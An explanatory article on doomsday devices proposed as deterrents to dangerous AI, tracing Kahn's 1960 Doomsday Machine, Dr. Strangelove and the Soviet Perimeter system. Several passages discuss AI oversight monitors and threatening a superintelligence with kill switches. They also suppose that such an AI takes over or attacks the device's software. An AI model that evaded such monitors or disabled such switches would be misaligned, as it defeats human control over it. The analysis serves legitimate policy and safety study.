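# Doomsday devices proposed as a deterrent to unsafe AI, and why people reject them

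## What a world-ending tripwire is and how the threat is meant to work

A world-ending tripwire is a mechanism set up in advance to destroy or disable the world, or at least civilization, if anyone builds a specified dangerous AI or if such an AI takes over. In the simplest case, a government builds a device that can end civilization and connects it to sensors that detect when anyone, anywhere, switches on an AI more capable than a stated limit. The government then tells everyone about the device, publishes the limit, and explains that no official can call the device off. The plan is that nobody will build the AI, because nobody wants to die, and the device will never be used.

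The doomsday device is the destructive part of such a mechanism, and the trigger is the part that determines whether the specified event has happened. A false trigger is a firing when nobody has built a dangerous AI. The idea is older than modern AI. The American strategist Herman Kahn described a "Doomsday Machine" for nuclear war in 1960. No government, AI company or research institute has publicly backed a world-destroying version aimed at AI, and most of the direct proposals are short posts on internet forums.

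### Other meanings of "tripwire"

In AI safety, "tripwire" usually means something much less drastic. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a test that, as the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 13* summarizes it, developers run on a system without its knowledge, shutting it down if it crosses some boundary. Companies now build similar monitors. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes an automated one at OpenAI that reads an AI agent's written reasoning and alerts staff when the agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, so the company loses some working time if the monitor is triggered by mistake.

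*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) uses "tripwire" to mean a capability threshold that triggers expensive precautions. A developer commits in advance that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and that it will delay the model if they are not. One candidate for X is the ability to advise a non-expert on producing a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction.

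The world-ending sense is closer to an older, military one. During the Cold War, the United States stationed troops in Western Europe partly to stand in the path of a Soviet invasion. An invading army would have had to destroy them. *Credible Commitments*, a text on deterrence, explains that Washington could hardly have accepted tens of thousands of American deaths and stayed out of the war, so its response became nearly automatic. One participant in the 2014 reading group applied the word to the film *Dr. Strangelove*, calling its doomsday machine a tripwire that would destroy the world, but confused the two sides, since the machine in the film belongs to the Soviets. The participant also said that people had seldom discussed automated self-destruction as a way to control AI.

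### Why anyone would consider it

People who take the idea seriously start from a bleak forecast about superintelligence, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Developers cannot yet make sure that an AI system has the goals they intend. The wrong goals are a nuisance in a weak system, but a superintelligence that had them might treat people as an obstacle and outplan everyone who tried to stop it, and developers would not get a second chance to correct its goals.

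Estimates of how likely this is vary widely. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 1,321 AI researchers answered a question about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Some people close to the work go higher. In September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher had publicly warned of human extinction, the company's head of alignment, Evan Hubinger, put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, has said about 50%, without naming a period. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports both figures. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the alignment researcher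 Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, regards extinction as the default outcome unless governments halt development. Less extreme alarm is now common. More than half of the AI researchers in a survey described in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) want to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems.

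These numbers are personal judgments, and they don't all refer to the same event or time span. But the spread matters because how likely people think AI catastrophe is affects how they see the device. Someone who puts the danger at 5% will worry mostly about the device, which might kill everyone by accident. Threatening the whole world begins to seem worthwhile only near the top of the range, where superintelligence means almost certain death.

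### Deterrence and the automatic response

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening a response that makes the act not worth doing. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay about threats between states, sets out seven conditions for it to succeed. The unwanted act must require crossing a red line. The threatener must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. The other side must believe that the threatener is both able and willing to respond. The threatened harm must outweigh what the other side hopes to gain, and the other side's decisions must depend on what it stands to gain or lose.

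A doomsday device threatens enormous harm, but the threat lacks credibility if a human has to press the button. Credibility is how far the threatened party believes that the other side would carry out the threat. Once the forbidden AI has come online, the threat has failed, and carrying it out would kill the threatener along with everybody else. A sane official would find some reason to wait. The AI's developer can foresee this and so builds the AI anyway.

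Nuclear strategists faced the same difficulty with mutual assured destruction (MAD), the standoff in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being attacked first. Goldstein and Salib (2025) explain in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that MAD depends on the "second strike", meaning that each side has enough weapons to retaliate after absorbing an attack. But a leader whose country has already been destroyed gains nothing by retaliating, so the threat relies on the attacker's uncertainty about what that leader would do. The superpowers avoided nuclear war under MAD, but *Lessons from the Cold War*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that they also had numerous close calls and built ever more dangerous arsenals. Their record is therefore weak support for the method.

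The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, described how a country can get around the problem of will by giving up its ability to back down. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so the enemy has the last chance to avoid a fight, by not advancing. Schelling argued that if a country could credibly bind itself to carry out a ruinous threat, whether it wished to or not, doing so would not be crazy, because a country that "might have to blow up the world" would never need to do it.

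He added, though, that the other side would have to understand the consequences beyond doubt and have control over its own actions. He also thought this belief would be hard to create, because the Soviets would expect Washington to think the matter over and find a way to give them what his children called "one more chance".

An automatic trigger removes the chance to back down after deterrence has failed, because nobody has to decide to carry out the threat. Many proposals use a dead man's switch, which acts when a person or signal disappears. Goldstein and Salib expect that nuclear states might turn to something similar if they feared a rival's AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most work). Such a state might adopt a "dead hand", a system that launches its weapons unless someone cancels the launch at regular intervals. It might even threaten to detonate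 its stockpile on its own soil rather than submit. Goldstein and Salib call these measures "extraordinarily dangerous" because they raise the risk of an accidental or rogue launch. That danger is hard to remove by better design, since whatever stops officials from backing down also stops them from correcting a mistake.

### Three possible targets

A threat needs someone to frighten, and the mechanism changes with the choice.

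When the threat is aimed at a company or laboratory, building a prohibited system sets off the device. The managers and engineers must believe that the device exists, that it will detect their project even if they hide it, and that their system exceeds the limit. They must also want to go on living, as most people do. *What would we do if alignment were futile?*, a forum post, argues that groups who truly believed their AGI would destroy the world would not deploy it. On that view, the laboratories that still need deterring are those confident in their own work, and the device would deter them by adding a danger they cannot dispute. But some builders already accept that AI could be catastrophic. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilization at 10–25%, a prediction that *An International Agreement to Prevent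 the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites, and Anthropic goes on building. To deter someone willing to take that risk, the device would have to make catastrophe nearly certain.

A rival state may have stronger reasons to press on. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes how a small lead could widen quickly once AI automates AI research, until one country outmatches all its competitors militarily. The MIRI essay observes that leaders will be very hard to deter if they expect the winner to dominate permanently and the loser to be subjugated. To be deterred, such leaders must believe that the device will detect a secret military programme as reliably as a public one, and they must value their people's survival above winning. Unlike ordinary threats, a world-ending tripwire could remove much of their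 fear of coming second, because nobody can win the race if the device responds to anyone's superintelligence, including its builder's. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, acknowledges that some nations might not understand the danger of superintelligence and might proceed regardless. The tripwire could still deter such a government, because its leaders could fear the device without believing that superintelligence is dangerous.

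Threatening the AI itself is a different undertaking. The AI already exists, so the trigger has to respond to a takeover, or to the deaths of large numbers of people, and the aim is to make the AI leave humanity alone. "Valuing" something need only mean, for a machine, acting so as to bring it about. The AI must know of the switch, conclude that it cannot disarm it, and value something that the switch would ruin, such as its own continued operation. *Strategies to prevent AI annihilation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, states the condition as a comparison: by the AI's own reckoning, the damage from the switches must be greater than the cost of keeping every human alive and happy. Allowing for doubt about whether the switches would work, one can write this as

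*p* × *D* > *C*

where *p* is the AI's estimate of the chance that they work, *D* the damage to its goals if they do, and *C* the cost of sparing humanity. The post's case is that *C* would be trifling for a system with the resources to spread through space, so even a modest *D* might do. A system clever enough to take over would presumably put a good deal of effort into lowering *p*.

Rather than leave *D* to chance, Ahrenbach suggests in *More Thoughts on the Human-AGI War* giving the AI a strong preference for self-preservation, so that people have something to threaten. He acknowledges the objection that anyone who could reliably instil that preference could instead instil one against killing humans, but answers that self-preservation seems easier to encode. He offers this as a hunch, and the whole approach depends on it. *Lessons from the Cold War* proposes a milder arrangement without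 a doomsday device, keeping data centres and other infrastructure dependent on human labour so that an AI that killed everyone would eventually lose the means to run.

### Destroying the world or disabling its technology

The phrase "destroy or disable" covers two acts whose death tolls may differ by billions. An AI needs chips and electricity to run, so disabling power grids, electronics or networks might stop it, doing terrible harm but leaving people alive to rebuild. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists partial grid shutdowns, electromagnetic-pulse weapons (which damage electronics over a wide area) and pervasive cyber weapons as possible subjects for research into last-resort measures against an AI that had spread to personal computers. According to the paper, nobody knows whether such a shutdown is technically feasible. In the 2014 reading group,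 a commenter who imagined switching off every computer and network for days expected millions of deaths and a depression lasting several years, but still thought the world might come out of it wiser.

The two acts also deter in different ways. MIRI's essay distinguishes denial, which persuades the other side that its act will fail, from punishment, which would leave it worse off even if the act succeeded. Disabling technology is largely denial, because the builder loses the AI. Destroying the world is purely punishment, and it falls on several billion people who had no part in building the AI. According to the essay, strategists often consider credible denial more stable, though it deters little if the attempt to stop the project looks likely to fail.

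### The argument in favour

The argument for a device that destroys the world assumes that a superintelligence, once it exists, will kill everyone. If somebody builds the AI anyway, everyone dies with or without the device, so firing it adds no loss. If fear of the device stops the builder, everyone lives who would otherwise have died. Having the device therefore never leaves humanity worse off and sometimes saves it, which makes it what game theorists call a weakly dominant choice. Ahrenbach relies on this reasoning when he says that the response could be as crude as "glassing the surface of the earth", because by assumption it happens only after humanity has fallen.

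The argument does not need the threat to be very effective. If *b* is the chance that somebody builds the AI when there is no device, and *b*′ the chance when there is one, then the device changes the chance that everyone dies from *b* to *b*′, and any reduction is a gain. The threat would be worth making even if it deterred only one builder in ten, as long as that builder might have been the only one to succeed.

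The reasoning is valid on two assumptions, that the AI would certainly kill everyone and that the device never fires without such an AI. Ahrenbach's version meets the first more easily, because his switch is supposed to fire only after humanity has already lost. A device aimed at laboratories or states has to fire while everyone is still alive, based on a prediction about what the new machine will do.

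## Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine, 1960

Herman Kahn published *On Thermonuclear War* in 1960, while he was a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked largely for the US Air Force. According to *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), the book grew out of twelve hours of lectures at Princeton and sold 30,000 copies. It introduced the general public to arguments that had mostly stayed among specialists.

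The Doomsday Machine takes up about ten pages of Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War*. *Air Force Magazine* reprinted parts of the passage as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). Kahn also discussed the same material in *The Arms Race and Some of Its Hazards*, an essay for the journal *Daedalus* (Kahn, 1960).

### The machine and why Kahn invented it

Kahn asked his readers to suppose that for about $10 billion the United States could build a device whose only function was to destroy all human life. The builders would protect it from attack, perhaps by burying it thousands of feet underground, and connect it to a computer linked to sensors all over the country. They would program the computer to set off the device, without a human order, if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States.

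Kahn wrote that the Doomsday Machine looked like the "ideal" deterrent against a direct attack, barring such things as coding errors, which he called an important technical consideration. If the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, ordered an attack, he would die along with the Soviet population. Kahn emphasized this because most deterrents kill populations and spare the people who made the decision.

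Kahn thought engineers could probably build a Doomsday Machine. In a footnote, he guessed that a well-supported project could have one, or something close to it, ready by 1970 for between $10 billion and $100 billion. Some especially well-prepared groups might survive it. He also insisted that the weapons of 1960 were nowhere near being Doomsday Machines, contrary to common claims.

Kahn did not want anyone to build a Doomsday Machine. American strategy in the 1950s relied on massive retaliation, the threat to answer aggression with overwhelming nuclear force, and many people took comfort in the idea that nuclear war was too horrible for anyone to start. If deterrence depends only on that horror, a weapon gets better as its consequences become more terrible and more certain. An officer who briefed his superiors on a new weapon, and considered only how well it would deter, might have to rank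 the Doomsday Machine above every alternative. The Washington Examiner's *Nuclear Philosopher* calls the machine ideal for anyone who really believed in massive retaliation. Yet the machine was plainly unacceptable, and Kahn concluded that some of the weapons then on offer might be unacceptable as well, or that people were talking about them in the wrong way, and "very likely both".

Kahn was also promoting his own policies. In another 1960 article, he argued that the United States needed to be able to fight and survive a nuclear war, with civil defence and larger forces for limited wars. He wrote that people who relied on threats of mutual homicide to prevent serious aggression short of a direct attack were ignoring how easily such conflicts get out of control. The Doomsday Machine helped him argue against people who thought terror was enough. His argument doesn't depend on his policies,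 because a reader can reject Kahn's shelters and still agree that something is wrong with a standard that ranks the Doomsday Machine first.

### The six features of a good deterrent

To find what was wrong with the standard, Kahn said a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. He thought the Doomsday Machine would probably beat any existing or proposed weapon on every count except control.

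The device would obviously frighten people. Kahn also gave several reasons why it would be "inexorable", meaning that the enemy could not stop the threat from being carried out. An enemy could hardly destroy the device in time, because the signal that set it off would travel faster than the shock wave from a bomb. The device's job was also simple, whereas an ordinary retaliatory force has to coordinate many complicated parts within seconds, in the wreckage of a country that has just been attacked, so there is reason to doubt that it would work. Finally, the machine had no operator who might hold back out of pity or because the enemy had threatened him.

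The machine's simplicity also made it persuasive, since even "the most simple-minded" could understand what it would do. It was cheap by military standards as well. In the same issue of *Daedalus*, the physicist Edward Teller put annual American military spending at $40 billion, so Kahn's lower figure equaled about three months of that spending. Kahn counted a low price as a virtue in a deterrent, but he was also comforted that the machine was expensive enough to attract a searching review, which he was sure it would fail.

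Kahn rated the machine as safer from accidents than Polaris submarines, Minuteman missiles or bombers on airborne alert, because it had very few buttons and its designers could see where trouble might start. But he still thought the chance of an accidental or unauthorized firing would be too high to accept. Elsewhere in the essay, he wrote that if radar operators mistook a flock of geese for bombers, the error was most unlikely to start a war unless one side had carelessly installed a quick-reacting system that it could not recall. The Doomsday Machine was such a system, although its trigger, five nuclear explosions, would be harder to mistake than a radar echo.

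Kahn argued that the Doomsday Machine was not controllable enough. However well a deterrent works, he wrote, "one must still examine the consequences of a failure", and a failure of this machine would kill too many people too automatically, with no chance for anyone to intervene. Putting a human in charge would not make it acceptable, because neither the United States nor its allies, and possibly not even the Soviet Union, would spend billions of dollars to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the whole world.

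He then tried to work out how many deaths a country would risk for its own security. The United States and its allies already lived, reluctantly, with the possibility that a failure of deterrence would kill one or two hundred million people at once. About three billion people were alive in 1960, so the machine would kill roughly fifteen to thirty times as many. To save lives on average, it would have to make war at least that many times less likely. Kahn did not do this calculation, and he doubted that people would judge the matter by averages. He argued that if the choice were explicit, Western countries would seriously consider weapons that deterred less but did less damage if deterrence failed, and even a dangerous degree of unilateral disarmament.

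### The Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine and the Homicide Pact Machine

The basic machine responds only to a nuclear attack on its owner. Kahn's Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine would deter lesser offences as well. Its computer would have everything it needed to be "well informed" about world affairs. The United States would write a detailed "Soviet Criminal Code" listing what the Soviets were not allowed to do, and would tell them that the computer would blow up the world if it detected a violation. Americans could then permanently stop worrying about defence.

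Kahn expected this to go wrong almost at once. The Soviets would rush to build their own machine and publish their own code. The two codes would be incompatible, since the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side from building a Doomsday Machine. Many people would regard building one as the worst provocation short of an attack, and some would consider it worse than an attack because the machine might kill many more people.

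Even if the Americans published first, and the Soviets believed them and gave up their own project, Kahn thought trouble "almost certain". Nobody could draw a useful and unambiguous line around most minor provocations, and doing so might be difficult even for major ones. The first time the two sides interpreted the code differently, the world would end. A vague line also makes the threat less credible. In his other 1960 article, Kahn advised against threatening world annihilation for any purpose except to deter an attack on one's own country. He wrote that neither enemies nor allies would believe such a threat, even if the country making it was serious, and particularly if the challenge was ambiguous.

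Kahn's Homicide Pact Machine, which he called the Suicide Pact Machine in *Daedalus*, limits the destruction to the two superpowers. Each stands ready to destroy the other if attacked, and neither buys defences that would let its own society survive. This is close to what strategists later called mutual assured destruction. Kahn granted that neutral countries and humanitarians should much prefer it to the Doomsday Machine. Policy makers also preferred it because they would rather die by the enemy's weapons than by their own, a reason he said intellectuals might not recognize.

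Kahn thought the pact, which the Doomsday Machine caricatured, had many of the same drawbacks in a milder form. He worried about the pact more because people no longer found it bizarre. By his account, the United States had come extremely close to adopting it as official policy.

### How audiences received it

Kahn had been wary of discussing the machine in case "some overenthusiastic colonel" issued a formal requirement for one. After two years of briefings, he reported that he need not have worried. The machine did not look professional to senior officers, and it looked even worse to senior civilians. He described it as "universally rejected", except by some intellectuals, especially certain scientists and engineers. He thought they had focused on making deterrence as effective as possible and overlooked everything else. He found their interest disquieting, but expected the cost to keep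 them from starting a project.

This account relies on Kahn's memory of his audiences. He did not say how many people he briefed, how many liked the machine, or what he asked them. They heard about it from a speaker who considered it absurd, presumably often with colleagues in the room. Still, their reaction went against what he had feared, and they included people whose job was to deter the Soviet Union, so it is reasonable evidence that the idea had little support among those who might have ordered the machine. It is much weaker evidence for his further claim that most decision makers would sooner accept near-surrender, or a large risk of surprise attack, than buy the machine, because none of them ever faced that choice.

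Kahn thought that, moral objections aside, the superpowers would refrain from building the machine mainly because both were fairly satisfied with the world as it was. But he thought that over the next one to three decades, a rich and technically capable country might be desperate or ambitious enough to gamble everything, as Germany had been in 1933. He named China as a candidate. He thought such a country would be more likely to use the machine as a shield than to threaten to destroy the world unless it got its way. Once nobody dared to attack it, it could bully its neighbours and punish anyone who interfered, perhaps by destroying two or three of their cities.

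By 1965 Kahn was dismissing the machine as impractical and unlikely to affect international relations directly, as *The New York Review of Books* noted in a review of his later book *On Escalation*. The reviewer joked about the public's picture of him as "Our Lord of the Doomsday Machine". Many people had assumed that Kahn, who invented the example, was advocating it. When *Air Force Magazine* reprinted the passage in 2014, it still defended him in the introduction, saying that nobody had opposed such thinking more than Kahn.

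### Leo Szilard's warning and the secret device in *Dr. Strangelove*

The idea of threatening everyone on Earth had reached the American public ten years before Kahn's book. In February 1950, soon after President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, four scientists discussed the weapon on an NBC radio programme, transcribed as *The Facts about the Hydrogen Bomb* (Bethe, Brown and colleagues, 1950). One of them was the physicist Leo Szilard, who had helped persuade the government to take up atomic energy in 1939. He warned that a country could alter hydrogen bombs to spread long-lived radioactive dust over the whole planet, and that enough of them would kill everybody. People came to call this a cobalt bomb. Szilard did not name cobalt on air, but gave it as an example in a footnote to the text that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1950) printed that April.

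Szilard expected listeners to ask who would want to kill everyone, and he answered with a story about a war. In his story, the United States is about to defeat Russia after ten years of fighting. The Russians announce that they will set off their bombs and kill everyone in the world if the Americans come any farther. Szilard did not think the Americans could go on, so in that sense Russia would be "invincible". The chemist Harrison Brown asked whether any nation would really do it. Szilard said that he did not know, but that either side might threaten to, and he asked who would risk ignoring the threat.

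Kahn's machine is more elaborate than Szilard's because it is meant to remove any doubt about whether the threat will be carried out, by leaving the decision to a computer. In Szilard's story a person still has to decide, and the threat works because the enemy cannot be sure what he will do. Szilard evidently thought that doubt would be enough when the stakes were this high, at least for a country close to defeat.

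David Lilienthal, who had just retired as chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, attacked the broadcast. He accused the scientists of belonging to a "new cult of doom" and of offering "ideas the Russians may not yet have thought of". His worry about the Russians was the same as Kahn's about the colonel. Szilard replied that he would not shout that the theatre was on fire to people looking for a hidden exit, but that he opposed keeping the fire secret if the theatre really was burning.

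Secrecy causes a different problem in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964). Daniel Ellsberg, who worked with Kahn at RAND, writes in a book excerpt on the website of the Chicago broadcaster WTTW that Kubrick borrowed the name and concept of the Doomsday Machine from Kahn, with whom he had discussed it. In the film, a deranged American general sends his bombers to attack the Soviet Union. The Soviet ambassador reveals only after the attack has begun that a nuclear explosion there will set off a device that destroys all human life. Dr. Strangelove, the president's scientific adviser, points out that the device cannot deter anyone if nobody knows about it. According to Shmoop's *Dr. Strangelove Warfare Quotes*, the ambassador explains that the premier had planned to announce it on Monday because he loves surprises.

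Lindley (2009), in *What I learned since I stopped worrying and studied the movie*, concludes that a threat creates no fear if nobody has communicated it. Kahn's list doesn't include this requirement separately, but he assumed it when he had the Americans inform the Soviets of their criminal code. Announcing the machine also carries a risk, since he expected the other side to treat its construction as a grave provocation and start building one too. In the film, the ambassador similarly explains that the Soviets built theirs because it cost a small fraction of a year's defence budget and because they feared a "doomsday gap" with the Americans.

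Announcing the machine might not have saved the world in the film. It could have led Washington to control its bombers more tightly, but the general was acting on a delusion about a communist plot and may not have been weighing consequences at all. The trigger threshold also mattered. The film's machine responds to one bomb, whereas Kahn's required five, so a single bomber getting through would not have set it off.

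### When the trigger is an AI

Kahn's device could be triggered by the creation of a dangerous AI rather than a nuclear attack on its builders' country. It would be just as frightening to anyone who believed their project would set it off, but convincing people of that would be harder.

Everybody understands what a nuclear explosion is, and neither side would dispute that five had occurred. But people disagree about which AI systems are dangerous, and a laboratory can sincerely believe that its own system falls below the limit. So although a world-ending tripwire for AI resembles Kahn's basic machine in its hardware, its trigger is much closer to that of the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine, because someone has to write a code of forbidden acts and a computer has to interpret it. Kahn's objection to that design applies almost unchanged, including his point that an ambiguous line makes the threat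 hard to believe. How well any trigger could recognize a dangerous AI is a separate technical question, but the tripwire already lacks the simplicity that made Kahn's basic machine persuasive.

The threat also becomes easier to escape. Kahn put his sensors on American soil, where the owner could guard them. To catch a foreign AI project, the sensors would have to watch other countries' data centres, and those countries could obstruct them or move the work elsewhere. If the device is meant to deter the AI itself, the AI may attack the device's computer through its software, and it then doesn't help that signals travel faster than a shock wave. A worldwide sensor network would also cost more than a domestic one, but this is probably the smallest of the difficulties.

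Kahn was relatively lenient about the risk of accidents because his machine had few parts and obvious weak points. A detector that has to judge the abilities of unfamiliar AI systems has neither advantage, and Kahn considered the risk too high even for his simpler machine.

A doomsday machine for AI would be harder to control than one built in 1960, because a limit on AI would need revision as methods changed. The 1960 trigger could have been set once and sealed, since "five nuclear bombs" would have meant the same thing twenty years later. With AI, somebody would have to keep the power to revise the limit. That person could relax it under pressure, and AI developers who expected this would take the threat less seriously. The same person could also add new offences to the list that would trigger the machine. Kahn thought that no Western government would pay to give a few individuals such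 power over the world.

Kahn's objection that the machine would kill too many people is weaker for anyone who is certain that a superintelligence would kill everyone anyway, but it still applies in full if the device is triggered by mistake.

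## The Soviet Perimeter system and the record of false alarms

The Soviet Union's Perimeter is the real weapons system closest to Kahn's trigger. Often called Dead Hand, it is a backup system for ordering a nuclear launch after an attack has killed the country's leaders. Like Kahn's computer, it addresses the problem that an enemy may hope to escape retaliation by killing the leaders quickly enough, in what strategists call a decapitation strike. Perimeter is not a doomsday device, because it launches ordinary nuclear missiles at an enemy and was not designed to kill everyone on Earth.

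*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), a New York Times article, gave the Western public an early account of Perimeter. Blair interviewed Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials corroborated key details. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles that took off forty minutes apart in what looked like an unremarkable test. According to Blair, the first was a communications rocket that relayed a launch order from space to the second, in its silo in Kazakhstan. In a war, such "command missiles" would fly over the Soviet missile fields and transmit launch orders directly to the surviving weapons, bypassing the local crews.

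### The conditions for a launch

*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes how a launch would have been ordered. In peacetime, Soviet missile forces could not physically carry out a launch order. If the early-warning system reported an attack, the political and military leaders would hold a conference call and, if they agreed, send a "preliminary command". This made a launch possible but did not order one. It also allowed a reserve command post to order the launch itself, but only if the post confirmed nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and established that it had lost both the leadership and the central command post of the General Staff, the military high command.

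Few people worked in the reserve post. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) puts three officers in a deep bunker. The political blog Daily Kos (2009) describes three or four in a buried concrete globe, with a checklist for confirming that the switch was on, that all contact with the Kremlin and the commanders had stopped, and that instruments showed incoming nuclear strikes. If all three conditions were met, they could launch the command missiles.

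It is unclear whether these officers were free to refuse, which is the most important question for people who cite Perimeter as a precedent. Blair wrote that a small team had to carry out certain mechanical procedures and that everything else was automatic. Such a team would be unlikely to stop a false trigger. Podvig says that nobody knows how much autonomy the officers had, but he concludes that somebody in the chain of command would still have had to assess the overall situation.

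A Soviet official told Podvig in 2002 that the system's designers meant the probability of an unauthorized launch to be comparable to that of a catastrophic asteroid collision. Nobody could have tested whether the system met this goal. The goal also covered only unauthorized launches, and officers who followed every rule could still have made a terrible mistake if their information was wrong.

### The fully automatic version

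Soviet engineers also designed a version without the officers, in which sensors for light, radiation and seismic shock would have launched the command missiles directly. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from interviews that an American contractor conducted for the Pentagon around the time of the Soviet collapse, and the interviews conflict.

Viktor Surikov, who had worked on missiles for more than thirty years, told Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*) that he and his subordinates had designed the automatic trigger. He said his institute's director and the Communist Party secretary for military industry had approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, evidently chief of the General Staff by then, rejected it on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin. Surikov said the trigger "was never realized". Yet nine months earlier, Korobushin had told Hines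 and colleagues that Dead Hand was in place and would launch every remaining missile without anyone pushing a button. When they asked whether an earthquake could trigger it by accident, he answered that the system was switched off and that people would activate it only in a crisis.

Other witnesses also disagreed about whether the Soviets deployed an automatic trigger. In *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, Burr and Savranskaya (2009) cite General Andrian Danilevich, who said the Soviets had explored automatic systems, found them "too dangerous and unreliable", and stopped developing them. Several other officials said the military had deployed the automatic trigger.

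Some of the disagreement may be about names. Rijmenants (2010), summarizing one of the interviews, describes Dead Hand as only one of two trigger systems for the command missiles, so a witness who said that "the system" existed might have meant the missiles themselves. That can't explain Korobushin's account, because he described the sensors. But he was boasting to an American that a US targeting policy would have been "futile", so he had a reason to make the system sound formidable. Surikov had no obvious reason to invent the rejection of his own design. The Soviet documents that Podvig cites also support Surikov, because they show that officials discussed an automatic mode in the 1980s, that it had too little support among the leadership, and that the command system never operated in that mode. The military probably considered a fully automatic trigger and turned it down, much as the American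 officers Kahn briefed had rejected his machine.

Even if Korobushin was right, switching the system on only in a crisis would have been a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Vitalii Kataev, a Party defence official who took part in the same interview, said his department had regarded the early 1980s as "a pre-wartime period" and had kept somebody on duty every night. By that standard, a crisis could last for years. Officers are also most likely to believe a false alarm during a crisis.

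Perimeter apparently still exists. Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* quotes Viktor Yesin, a former senior officer in Russia's missile forces, as saying that it works and has "even been improved". He did not explain how. He also said that Russia would have few missiles left to launch by the time Perimeter was needed.

### Secrecy and the pressure to launch early

If Perimeter was meant to deter the United States, keeping it secret defeated the purpose, as Dr. Strangelove says of the doomsday machine in the film. Soviet officials were aware of this problem. According to Podvig, the plan for an automatic mode included telling the adversary when that mode was switched on, presumably to discourage a decapitation strike. But the leadership did not adopt the plan, and the Soviet Union never tried to explain its launch procedures to the Americans. Podvig doubts that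 an explanation would have helped, since Americans were sceptical when Moscow promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first.

Some of the secrecy was probably ordinary military caution, because an enemy who understood the backup system could plan to destroy it. But Perimeter may also have been meant to reassure the Soviet leaders themselves, which did not require the Americans to know about it. A leader who hears that missiles are on their way has only minutes to act, and he may fear that if he waits, he will die before he can respond. If a reliable backup can retaliate after his death, he can wait to see whether the missiles are real. On this argument, Perimeter made an accidental war less likely.

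Podvig's account of Soviet planning supports the argument. Soviet radars were too close to home to give leaders much warning time, so in the late 1960s planners decided against launching on warning alone and chose to retaliate after absorbing an attack. One document assumed that only about 15 percent of the mobile launchers would survive, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Podvig concludes that Soviet commanders were not under pressure to "use them or lose them".

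Surikov remembered things differently, telling Hines and colleagues that knowledgeable leaders did not believe Soviet forces could absorb an attack and respond effectively, and that the basic Soviet position was therefore to strike first. If he was right, Perimeter can't have reassured the people who understood it best. Podvig's version is better supported because it also fits the way the command system worked, but a backup only reassures leaders who trust it. The official position has since moved toward responding sooner. Since 2020, Russia's published nuclear doctrine has listed reliable data on a missile launch as possible grounds for nuclear use, although Podvig thinks this may be partly intended to keep attackers guessing.

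Perimeter gave Soviet leaders more time to discover that an alarm was false. An automatic world-ending device would leave no time for that, although one could similarly argue that a government that trusted it would have less reason to bomb a rival's data centre on thin evidence.

### The main false alarms

Missile warning systems produce doubtful signals all the time. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the US Senate's armed services committee, counted the conference calls in which American duty officers assessed such signals. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, the officers held 3,703 routine calls and another 147 about detections that might have been a threat to North America. Only four cases went to a higher level, with more senior officers. A falling piece of an old rocket prompted one of these, and a real Soviet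 training launch prompted another. None reached the highest level, which includes the president.

The other two cases were the famous ones. On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. Six minutes later, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles, and the leaders decided not to retaliate. A technician had mistakenly put a training tape into a working computer at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* instead attributes the false alarm to routine testing of an overworked computer, and Hart and Goldwater say only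 that simulated data accidentally entered the system.

In the best-known story about that night, the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was about to telephone President Carter when he learned that the alarm was false. Notes by his military assistant, General William Odom, have since raised doubts about Brzezinski's account of the call. Brzezinski may have combined two alarms in his memory.

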